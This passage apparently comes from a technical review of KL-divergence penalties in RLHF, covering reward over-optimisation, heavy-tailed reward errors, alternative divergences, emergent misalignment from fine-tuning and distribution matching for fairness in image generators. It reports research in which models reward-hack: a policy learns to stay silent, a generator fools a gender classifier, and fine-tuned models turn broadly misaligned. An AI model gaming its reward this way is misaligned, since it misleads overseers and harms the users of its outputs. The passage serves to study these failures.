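Checking the first premise takes a lot of sampling. If a developer draws 3,000 answers from the reference and finds nothing bad, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of bad answers is below about one in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million samples with no bad answers.

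The penalty can do harm when the unwanted behaviour is common in the reference. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study automatic checkers that accept some wrong answers, such as code that passes its tests but fails on other inputs. If training has made such answers rarer, the penalty pulls the policy back toward them. They prove that no method relying only on the checker's verdicts and the policy's outputs can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. Their remedy is to audit some accepted answers for correctness.

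*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) measured a loss of this kind. In one setting, the share of accepted answers that were wrong was about 10 points lower after training than in the base model. Raising β to 0.3 cancelled that improvement, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

### Reward over-optimisation

Most tests of the second premise measure average quality rather than a particular bad output. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the standard early experiment. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the experiment used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels, and the policy was trained only on a proxy's scores.

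The proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern called *over-optimisation*. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted the gold score with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta' d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta'\ln d)$$

where α and β′ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods (β′ isn't the penalty weight). The first formula came from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. More preference data for the proxy gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. A policy five times larger peaked at almost the same divergence.

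These runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, which had the same effect as ending the run sooner. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

Later work partly supports this. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and a stronger judge found similar reward hacking at every weight. But in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it, as in several of the comparisons by Ackermann and colleagues. The early-stopping account is consistent with both findings. A penalised run beats an unpenalised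 one that has gone well past its peak, but stopping the unpenalised run at the right moment might have worked equally well. The 2025 paper's pessimistic reward model, which is designed not to overrate unfamiliar answers, worked better without the penalty.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Its formula relates performance to the KL budget and the amount of preference data, and accounts for 97–99% of the variation. A proxy trained on less data becomes unreliable sooner, so no single KL budget is safe for every reward model.

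### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the reward as true quality plus an error, and show that much depends on how quickly large errors become rare. They become rare at least exponentially fast if the error distribution is *light-tailed*, and more slowly than any exponential if it is *heavy-tailed*.

Suppose the chance of a reward error above t is 1/t³ under the reference, a heavy tail. Errors above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. A policy that increases this to one in a thousand gains at least 1 point of average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats from the reference. Increasing the probability of errors above a million to one in a million gives the same minimum gain with a divergence of 0.00003 nats. If the chance of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, a light tail, either change would require a divergence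 of about 1 nat. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can therefore reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence. The sum Z in the closed-form optimum is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no best policy.

The theorem implies less danger than the name "catastrophic Goodhart" suggests. If true quality is light-tailed, it approaches the reference's as the divergence shrinks to zero, so the policy earns a huge reward while being no better than the reference, but not much worse. The result matters most for safety when the rare high-scoring outputs do damage out of proportion to their frequency.

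Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and found little sign of them. Scores for 16,000 answers written by a chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the highest-scoring one they found 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so more extreme ones could exist. A reward with a fixed maximum, such as an automatic check that gives 0 or 1, can't have a heavy upper tail.

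If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. Light tails may not be enough if the error depends on quality. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but is noisy on middling ones. Its errors can average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores will go almost entirely to middling answers. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared light-tailed, so they suspect that dependence between error and quality explains the fall in Gao and colleagues' curves.

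### Penalties that charge more for rare outputs

*Chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference's, not its logarithm as KL does, and subtracts one:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1$$

The *Rényi divergence* of order 2 equals ln(1 + χ²), which puts χ² on the same scale as KL. The Rényi divergence and KL are similar for ordinary changes. For example, raising an output's probability from 50% to 90% gives a KL of 0.37 nats and a Rényi divergence of 0.49. But raising it from one in a million to 10% gives 1.06 and 9.2. A Rényi penalty can therefore block large increases in rare outputs while still allowing common ones to change considerably.

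Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence of any order above 1 bounds how far the reward can rise, even for many heavy-tailed rewards. They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B by raising the reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which keeps the ranking but exaggerates the extremes. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but typically rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties.

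This shows the mechanism but is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because Zhang and colleagues made the heavy tails themselves. They also kept β at 1, and a Rényi penalty of order 2 or more is never smaller than the KL penalty on the same policy, so part of the improvement may come from a stronger pull toward the reference. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* cites separate work in which a mixed chi-squared penalty reduced over-optimisation more than reverse KL did.

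Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach chi-squared by another route. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the situations and actions that a base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's. If the correlation is r, then

$$\frac{\text{gain in true reward}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\text{gain in proxy}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

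where each σ is a standard deviation under the base policy. At r = 0.8, a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation with χ² = 1 is sure to raise the true reward by at least half a standard deviation. At χ² = 4 the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

The χ² here compares which situations the two policies reach as well as what they do in each. This is the same as comparing answers for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but it can be very different from comparing actions for an agent that acts many times. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its actions but left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

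The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The last four columns show what the penalty compared and which divergence it used.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Actions, KL | Actions, χ² | States and actions, KL | States and actions, χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
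| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

Training collapsed without a penalty, and every penalty prevented this. For insulin dosing, comparing visited states mattered far more than the choice of divergence. For the chatbot, using chi-squared instead of KL gained only 0.13, less than the spread between KL runs (0.27). Laidlaw and colleagues report each penalty at its best strength, which they found by measuring the true reward, so a developer who can't measure the true reward would have to guess the strength.

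So far these alternatives have not displaced KL, which Lambert describes as the most popular choice in RLHF as of 2026.

### Closeness to a copy

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the third premise can fail even if the first two hold. In a slight variation on their example, a trusted coin always lands tails, and a copy of it gives heads a probability of 1%. The copy approximates the trusted coin well, since KL(trusted ‖ copy) is only 0.01 nats. A policy trained with a penalty toward the copy can raise the probability of heads to 10% with a KL(policy ‖ copy) of 0.14 nats. Yet KL(policy ‖ trusted) is infinite, because the trusted coin never lands heads.

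A policy can stay close to a copy of a trusted model and still do things the trusted model never does. Imitation training minimises forward KL, which penalises the copy only slightly for giving those things a small probability. The RLHF penalty then measures the policy against the copy, so the reward can amplify those small probabilities.

Better imitation doesn't necessarily remove unsafe behaviour. An ideal Bayesian imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how a person behaves and gives shorter ones more initial weight. One hypothesis describes an ordinary careful person. Another describes someone who acts identically until some event that has never happened, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. Both have made the same predictions so far, so the data hasn't changed their relative weight. If the extra instruction takes 20 bits to write, the second hypothesis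 has about a millionth of the first one's weight.

When the event occurs, a reward-maximising policy can act as the second hypothesis predicts. Its total divergence from the imitator then grows by at most about 14 nats, however long the policy continues, because the imitator soon assigns high probability to the new behaviour. The size of this increase depends on the length of the instruction, and "maximise reward" is short. How carefully the imitated people behaved makes no difference. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

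A chi-squared penalty doesn't fix this problem. When a policy switches completely to behaviour that had probability q under the reference, its Rényi divergence is ln(1/q) at every order, the same as KL. Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance, another common measure, is worse. Limiting it makes only reward-maximising actions more likely, even if the reference is a perfect copy. A limit on KL still rules out actions that have zero probability under the reference.

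### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. A policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The policy was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies, as scored by a small classifier. They built the policy so that its KL divergence from Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over an episode of up to 256 tokens, rather than penalising the divergence.

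With a budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The first few silences used much of the budget, but after them Mixtral assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing used little more. With 10 nats, the policy did the same thing less reliably. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untrained model's conversations to the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time.

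Averaging the penalty per token would hide this, because 20 nats over 256 tokens is only 0.08 nats per token. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was about as frequent as in shorter ones under 10 nats, and more frequent under 20.

Cohen and colleagues also argue that the policy had moved further from human conversation than from Mixtral. A budget of 10 nats lets a policy switch completely to behaviour that has a probability of about one in 22,000 under the reference model, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. This is plausible, but they did not search any training data.

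The paper describes the experiment's limits. Silence was simple and probably earned the highest reward, but the high reward wasn't what made it simple, so the experiment doesn't support the claim that reward-maximising policies generally have short descriptions. Mixtral is not a Bayesian imitator, and both it and the training were too weak to produce the failure in the theorem. The outcome was bad but not catastrophic. The experiment shows that a fairly tight limit on divergence from the trusted model can still allow a lasting switch to odd, simple behaviour.

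### An imitator that asks for help

Their alternative is a *pessimistic* imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one hypothesis gives action A 90% and action B 10%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the imitator gives A 60% and B 10%. It asks a human for help the remaining 30% of the time.

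If the true description of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then also within that budget of the person, which fixes the problem with the third premise. In the coin example, the imitator would give heads a probability of zero.

A drawback is that somebody has to answer the imitator's questions. In an unfamiliar situation, the hypotheses may disagree so much that the imitator mostly asks. An earlier theorem shows that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over time. This allows the probability to fall as slowly as t⁻⁰·⁴, in which case the imitator would still ask at one step in 250 after a million steps. Cohen and colleagues have no experiments with such an imitator because nobody knows how to compute one at a useful scale. They also accept that staying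 close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

### A penalty against misalignment from fine-tuning

The third premise is easier to satisfy when the trusted behaviour is the reference model's own. For example, a company that lets customers fine-tune its model has already tested the original and wants to keep most of its behaviour. The risk in fine-tuning is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly elsewhere. Training on insecure code, for instance, can lead a model to suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question.

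Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 subtly harmful answers from each of four subjects, with and without a KL penalty toward the original model. They then asked it general questions, and another model judged the answers. The table shows the share judged misaligned without and with the penalty, from single runs.

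| Training data | General questions | Questions on the trained subject |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% → 0.4% | 51.6% → 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% → 2.2% | 22.7% → 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% → 1.6% | 51.7% → 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% → 2.0% | 16.8% → 6.6% |

The penalty removed at least 90% of the misalignment on general questions, though the rate stayed above the original model's 0.08%. It also reduced bad answers on the trained subject by 31–62%. Losing those answers does no harm in itself, but it shows that the model learned less of what its training data taught. Misalignment fell much more on general questions, so slower learning probably doesn't explain the whole drop there.

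Harmless tasks give a better measure of the cost:

- **Redefined arithmetic.** The model had to simplify expressions in which symbols such as + and × had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30–38% on the three versions with swaps. With the penalty, the model scored 0–1%, the same as before training.
- **Questions in Faroese.** The original model scored 0%, ordinary fine-tuning 41.6% and fine-tuning with the penalty 44.6%.
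- **Grade-school mathematics.** Reinforcement learning raised a smaller model from 66.3% to 90.7%, or to 87.7% with the penalty.

A zero score before training doesn't predict whether the penalty will block a task, since the model started near zero on both of the first two tasks. The original model's predictions are probably confident about the meaning of + and uncertain in Faroese, and moving away from a confident prediction increases KL more.

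Kaczér and colleagues got the best balance by mixing in 5% ordinary instruction examples instead, chosen because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the aligned model did. This cut general misalignment by 94% on average without stopping the model from learning the arithmetic, though the model gave more incoherent answers than with the KL penalty. They also cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which a little further training without the penalty brought misalignment back, so the penalty protects the model only while whoever controls the training keeps applying it.

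### When the argument holds

Staying close to a trusted model guarantees that a rare bad action stays rare only if the total divergence is very small. If the trusted model takes the action with probability one in a million, the trained model's probability is certain to stay below one in a thousand only if the divergence over the whole episode is under about 0.006 nats. The smaller divergence budget in the Mixtral experiment was 10 nats. For an agent that acts many times, the comparison between the two models also has to cover the situations the agent reaches.

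To show that the reference behaves well, the developer has to test the reference itself in the situations where the trained policy will work. Knowing that it learned from careful people isn't enough, because an imitator still gives some probability to things those people would never do. In untested situations, the developer needs another safeguard, such as a human to ask.

The intended change also has to fit within the budget. This is realistic for a light adjustment to a well-tested chatbot, where the reference already covers the questions and most of the good answers. It is much less realistic for an agent learning new skills over thousands of steps, because a budget small enough to give the guarantee would also prevent most of the learning.

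## Training toward a distribution that someone has specified

A developer who wants half of a model's biographies to be about women may have no dataset or earlier model with that mix, but can still specify the target as a number and train toward it. This is difficult because the number describes the whole set of outputs, while a reward scores one output at a time.

### Why a fixed reward misses the target

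Rewarding pictures of women leads to 100% women unless something balances the reward, such as a KL penalty. With the penalty, the 90/10 CEO generator ends at 50/50 if pictures of women earn β ln 9 ≈ 2.2β more than pictures of men. But that reward multiplies the odds of a woman by nine on every prompt. A prompt that gave equal shares would end at 90% women, and one that gave 90% women would end at 98.8%. The developer would need a different reward for each prompt, calculated from the generator's current mix for that prompt.

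Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, contrast maximising a reward with *distribution matching*, in which the developer defines a target distribution and trains the model to approximate it. They argue that a reward on single sequences can't express a requirement such as gender balance across outputs, which is true of a reward alone but too strong once there is a KL penalty. With the penalty, the closed-form optimum equals the target if the reward is β ln(target/reference) and the reference can produce everything the target can. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, calls RLHF a special case of distribution matching. In practice, the final mix of outputs in RLHF depends on the developer's choice of reward, reference and β, whereas in distribution matching the developer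 chooses the mix first and calculates the rest from it.

### The closest distribution that meets the requirement

Many distributions would make half the biographies about women, including one that alternates between two fixed texts. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, choose the one closest to the base model. Let a(x) be the base model's probability for text x, and let φ(x) be 1 if the text is about a woman and 0 otherwise. The target is

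$$p=\arg\min_{c}\ \mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim c}[\varphi(x)]=0.5$$

and the solution has the same form as Jia, Meng and colleagues' correction toward training-set ratios:

$$p(x)\;\propto\;a(x)\,e^{\lambda\varphi(x)}$$

where λ is whatever number makes the average come out at 0.5.

For a single yes-or-no feature, splitting the divergence into two parts shows why:

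$$\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,a)=\sum_g c(g)\ln\frac{c(g)}{a(g)}+\sum_g c(g)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(c(\cdot\mid g)\,\|\,a(\cdot\mid g)\big)$$

Here g stands for the group, women or men. The requirement fixes the group shares and therefore the first sum. The second sum is zero if the outputs within each group keep their original proportions, so the smallest change that meets the requirement is to scale each group up or down as a whole.

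Moving the CEO generator from 90/10 to 50/50 multiplies the probability of every picture of a woman by 5 and of every picture of a man by 5/9. The odds of a woman rise ninefold, so λ = ln 9 ≈ 2.20. The new distribution's KL divergence from the original is about 0.51 nats, the smallest possible for any distribution with equal shares. With several requirements, each feature gets its own λ. If every output has to meet a requirement, such as being about sport, the target gives zero probability to outputs that don't.

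The method therefore uses a normative target for the stated feature and a reference policy for everything else. The overall mix of other attributes can still change even if the proportions within each group stay the same. If 90% of the women and 50% of the men in the pictures are young, young people make up 54% of the original output and 70% of the balanced output. A developer who wants the age mix to stay the same must also require that.

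### Training the model toward it

To find λ, Khalifa and colleagues draw a large batch of texts from the base model, weight each one by exp(λφ), and adjust λ until the weighted average of φ is close to the required value. Their base model was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women, so reaching 50% meant multiplying the odds that a biography was about a woman by about 12.5.

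The formula can now score any text, but the model still generates the old mix. Training lowers the forward divergence KL(p ‖ π) by sampling texts and weighting the ordinary training loss on each one. The weight is the text's probability under the target divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The target's unknown normalising constant only changes the size of the updates. At first the samples come from the base model, so this amounts to reweighting the base model's own samples, with biographies of women counting 12.5 times as much as biographies of men. When the policy in training gets closer to the target than the current source of samples, it becomes the new source. Switching sources speeds up training most when the desired feature is rare.

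Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues later made the updates less noisy by subtracting a constant from the weights. After rescaling, each text's weight is p(x)/π(x) − 1, where p is the target distribution and π is the generator's. If the generator produces 90% men and 10% women and the target is 50/50, the weights are +4 for women and −0.44 for men. Once the generator reaches 50/50, both weights are zero and the push stops, whereas a fixed reward would keep pushing past that point.

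The table shows the results of two experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, one with a single requirement and one with four requirements at once.

| Experiment | Share of biographies about | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One requirement | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four requirements | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| Four requirements | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Four requirements | Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
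| Four requirements | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |

In each of four further runs, every biography had to be about one given profession and half had to be about women. Between 75% and 93% of the biographies were about the given profession, and 29–38% were about women. Science, the rarest profession at the start, had the lowest percentages on both.

Every share rose but stayed well short of the requirement. Part of the shortfall may come from the search for λ, which stopped once the squared gap to the requirement was below 0.01. For a single share, that allows an error of ten percentage points, so the calculated target may have had only about 40% women. The share for science was 20 points short, which is more than the stopping rule allows, so training must also have fallen short of the calculated target.

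Khalifa and colleagues studied this with a simpler requirement, that every text contain the word "amazing". They generated a million texts with GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained the word, and used standard fine-tuning to train GPT-2 on most of them. The model that best predicted the held-out texts used the word in only 56% of the texts it generated, and models that used it more often had overfit. The researchers suggest that some requirements are hard to meet without moving far from the base model. But there were only about 4,100 training texts, so a lack of data could explain the result equally well.

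Training a policy to match a distribution can keep its output more varied. Khalifa and colleagues compared 10,000 samples from each method when the text had to be "very positive". A policy trained with PPO on a KL-penalised reward wrote the same sentence, a thank-you to supporters of journalism, 4,418 times. A policy trained to maximise probability under the target distribution, instead of matching it, wrote that sentence in all 10,000 samples. The examples they print from their own method, which matches the distribution, each appeared once. Across all 17 requirements of this kind, the PPO policies met the requirement slightly more often than their method did but wrote less varied text. A different penalty weight might have narrowed that gap.

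### Assigning targets to a batch of images

An image generator can learn a target more directly, because training can pass a signal from a classifier back through the drawing process. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* does this with a *distributional alignment loss*, which works on a batch of pictures for one prompt:

1. The generator draws the batch, and a classifier estimates the probability that each face belongs to each group.
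2. The algorithm draws a random set of labels from the target distribution, one per picture, and matches labels to pictures so that the classifier's estimates would have to change as little as possible in total.
3. It averages this matching over many possible sets of labels. Each picture gets its most frequent label as its target, and pictures whose label is too uncertain get none.
4. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to each picture's target label, and training lowers it by changing the generator.

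For gender, the batches had 24 pictures, the target was 50/50 and the certainty threshold was 80%. These settings imply that the ten pictures that look most like women get the label "woman", the ten that look most like men get "man", and the four in the middle get no label. If the generator has drawn two women, eight pictures of men also get the label "woman", and training aims to turn them into pictures of women.

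This loss alone could damage the rest of the picture, so the method adds two others. One compares each picture with the one that a frozen copy of the generator draws from the same starting noise. This comparison applies weakly to pictures that have to change group, and most weakly to their faces. The other loss penalises faces that don't resemble any in a collection of real photographs. The training has three references: a chosen target for the group shares, the original generator for the rest of the scene, and the photo collection for what a face looks like.

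The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 1,000 occupations for training and 50 others for testing. The main measure is the difference between two groups' shares for each occupation, averaged over occupations. When there are more than two groups, it is also averaged over pairs of groups. For gender, 0 means equal shares and 1 means only one gender appears.

| Target | Gender gap | Race gap (four groups) |
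|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Equal gender shares | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Equal race shares | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Equal shares of every gender and race combination | 0.16 | 0.09 |

A gap of 0.23 is closer to balance than it looks, because the test used only 60 pictures per occupation, and at that sample size even a perfectly balanced generator would show an average gap of about 0.10 by chance. Training five tokens placed before the prompt, while leaving the generator unchanged, reduced the gender gap almost as much, to 0.24.

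Correcting race alone slightly widened the gender gap. Correcting gender and race together reduced the share of people over about 40 from 20.2% in the original generator's pictures to 14.7% in the corrected ones. The young-CEO calculation predicts this kind of side effect, though the fine-tuning could also have changed ages in other ways.

To fix this, the researchers also set a target for age of 75% young and 25% old. They chose uneven shares to show that the method isn't limited to equal ones. On average, 24.8% of the people in the resulting images were old, and the standard deviation between occupations fell from 26 points to 9. The original generator had, for example, drawn senators only as old people. The researchers applied the age target within each combination of gender and race, because a target for the overall shares would allow a generator to draw every woman young and half of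 the men old.

The side effects depended on which part of the generator they trained. Training the network that produces the image sometimes spoiled skin texture. It also led the generator to produce faces that the classifier labelled as one gender but a person would see as the other. This is reward hacking, with the classifier acting as the reward model. Training the part that processes the prompt mostly avoided both problems, and the paper recommends it. Even so, in a small, subjective check on prompts unrelated to occupations, the lead author found some less natural faces, noisier cartoons and a poorer likeness of Snoop Dogg. When the training covered sports and personal descriptions as well as occupations, more faces seemed to blend male and female features.

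The correction also carried over only partly to other wording. On 40 captions from real pictures, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting.", the race gap fell from 0.39 to 0.30, much less than it fell on the training template.

### Rewards that depend on the whole batch

Reinforcement learning can handle a requirement on a set of outputs if the reward for each output depends on the others. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, count the groups in a batch of N pictures for one prompt. A picture from group k, which has N_k members, starts with a reward of

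$$\ln\frac{N-N_k}{N_k}$$

In a batch of 18 images of men and 2 of women, each image of a woman gets a reward of about 2.2 and each image of a man gets −2.2. With 10 of each, every reward is zero. With more than two groups, Chen and colleagues subtract the average over groups so that balance still gives zero. Their target is equal shares, but subtracting the formula's value at a different target would make the reward zero there instead. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they report much better balance in gender, race and age with image quality kept high, and some reward hacking that needed separate fixes.

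*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) rewards a set of pictures for collectively covering the target groups. Its fairness score was 0.18 to 0.26 higher than that of a count-based reward, depending on the classifier. The trained generator was still far from equal shares. All five racial groups appeared in 19% of its batches of 16 pictures, compared with 9% for the original generator and 86% for a generator that drew the groups equally often.

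A language model can word the same answer in many ways, which is a problem for a target distribution over whole strings. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, instead set the target over final answers, regardless of the reasoning that led to them. *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how each round computes a target from a group of sampled answers and then turns it into a reward for each sample. Suppose seven of ten samples give one answer and three give another. A target for consistency could put all the probability on the majority answer, while a target for variety could weight answers by inverse frequency, giving the majority answer 30% and the other 70%. The same procedure can serve either aim, so the choice of target needs a separate argument.

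### A population's answers as the target

A common proposal is for a language model to match the spread of answers in a human population. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model *distributionally pluralistic* with respect to a population if it is as likely as that population to give each answer. In a US survey on what the federal government should do for future generations, 53.8% called more education spending a top priority, 34.0% called it important but not a top priority, 8.2% called it a lower priority, and 3.9% said it shouldn't be done. A model that matched the respondents would give those answers at those rates.

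Sorensen and colleagues contrast distributional pluralism with two other aims. An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers in one response, and a *steerable* model takes whichever perspective the user requests. Xiao and colleagues' preference matching closely resembles distributional pluralism, but its target comes from a reward model instead of recorded answers.

Ordinary alignment training tends to move models away from the population's distribution of answers. Sorensen and colleagues compared models from before and after such training, all now old, with survey answers. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is symmetric and is zero for identical distributions. The distance to US answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. By comparison, the distance between US and Japanese respondents' answers was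 0.26. The only exception to the move away from the population was GPT-3 on a personality test, where the two versions may not have been directly comparable.

Training directly on survey shares can reverse the drift. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with the ordinary training loss on the share of respondents who chose each option. Jo compared the model's answers with the survey's using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far along the ordered options. On questions left out of training, the average distance fell from 0.22 for the original model to 0.13. Flattening the original model's probabilities by one fixed amount reduced it only to 0.17. Training on a single topic, such as politics, also improved the match on almost every other topic.

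Jo found that the model trained on surveys became less accurate on almost all of the 15 subjects shown from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and less certain of its answers. It had learned to spread probability over the letters A to D, and it probably did the same on questions with one right answer. A second model, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, improved on MMLU but cut off about a third of its short stories and told jokes without punchlines. Its training answers were only a few words long, so it may have learned to stop early. These results show that training a model to match a population on one task can change its behaviour on others, but they come from one small model and do not show how large the effect would be in a current system.

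### When matching a population is a sensible goal

This goal is most suitable when someone will look at many outputs together. A researcher who pilots a questionnaire on 1,000 simulated respondents needs rare answers to appear about as often as they do in reality, so a model that always gave the most common answer would be useless. Sorensen and colleagues list simulations, survey design and the study of internet culture among the uses, and customer support as a setting where randomness is unwelcome.

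Someone who asks a question once sees only one sample from the distribution. About one user in 26 would be told that the government should not increase education spending, with no sign that most people disagree. A voter who wants to know how a ballot measure will go, one of Jo's examples, needs an estimate of the vote shares rather than a randomly chosen opinion. A model can give every user the same answer by reporting the distribution instead of sampling from it.

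The difference between reporting a population's beliefs and adopting them matters most for questions of fact. Suppose 30% of a population believes that antibiotics kill viruses. A model that matches the population would give a false answer 30% of the time when asked whether they do, and a more accurate survey would not fix this. If someone asks what share of the population believes it, the model should answer 30%.

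Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the target to reasonable answers, partly because proportional matching also reproduces harmful views. But their definition can count an answer as reasonable because a significant part of the population agrees with it, which would allow the false belief about antibiotics. They also allow further restrictions from above, so a developer could remove the false answer and rescale the others. If the answers are at 50%, 20% and 30%, dropping the last leaves the others at about 71% and 29%. The target is then an edited version of the population's distribution, and the edit needs its own justification.

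For questions without a correct answer, the remaining difficulty is choosing which population to match. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the objective from the human reference, which might be a whole population, a country or a subgroup, because a claim of pluralism can be tested only when both are stated. Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) go further in *PolyAlign* and train toward separate human distributions for different languages, kinds of interaction and response lengths. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that shares of opinion also reflect inequality and change over time. A model trained on one year's survey keeps giving that year's answers until somebody retrains it, which is right for a simulation of that year but would lead a general assistant to present old opinions as current ones.

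## Equal shares, real-world shares or context in images of people

The prompt "a doctor" doesn't specify gender, race or age, but nearly every picture of a doctor suggests all three. A developer who corrects an image generator therefore has to choose a mix of people for such prompts. Smith and colleagues find two rival targets in the research: equal shares for every group (*demographic parity*) and shares that match outside statistics (*proportional representation*). Others argue that no single mix suits every prompt and that the choice should depend on context.

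### How pictures change beliefs

Supporters of equal shares and of real-world shares both appeal to the effect of pictures on viewers. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) tested this effect with image search. People in the US estimated what percentage of workers in an occupation were women, then estimated again two weeks later after seeing search results with a manipulated share of women. Their first estimates already followed the official figures closely (R² = 0.72). In the best-fitting model of the second estimates, the first estimate had a weight of 0.80 and the share of women in the pictures had a weight of 0.07.

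In their summary, Kay and colleagues describe this as a shift of about 7%, which is easy to misread as seven percentage points. The size of the shift in points depends on the share of women in the pictures. Langston (2015), in a news release about the study, reports that women made up 11% of Google's top 100 pictures for "CEO" and 27% of US CEOs. With a weight of 0.07, someone who saw 50% women instead of 11% would give a later estimate about 2.7 points higher. This is a small effect, measured immediately after a single viewing. Kay and colleagues suggest that the effects of repeated exposure could add up, but they did not test this.

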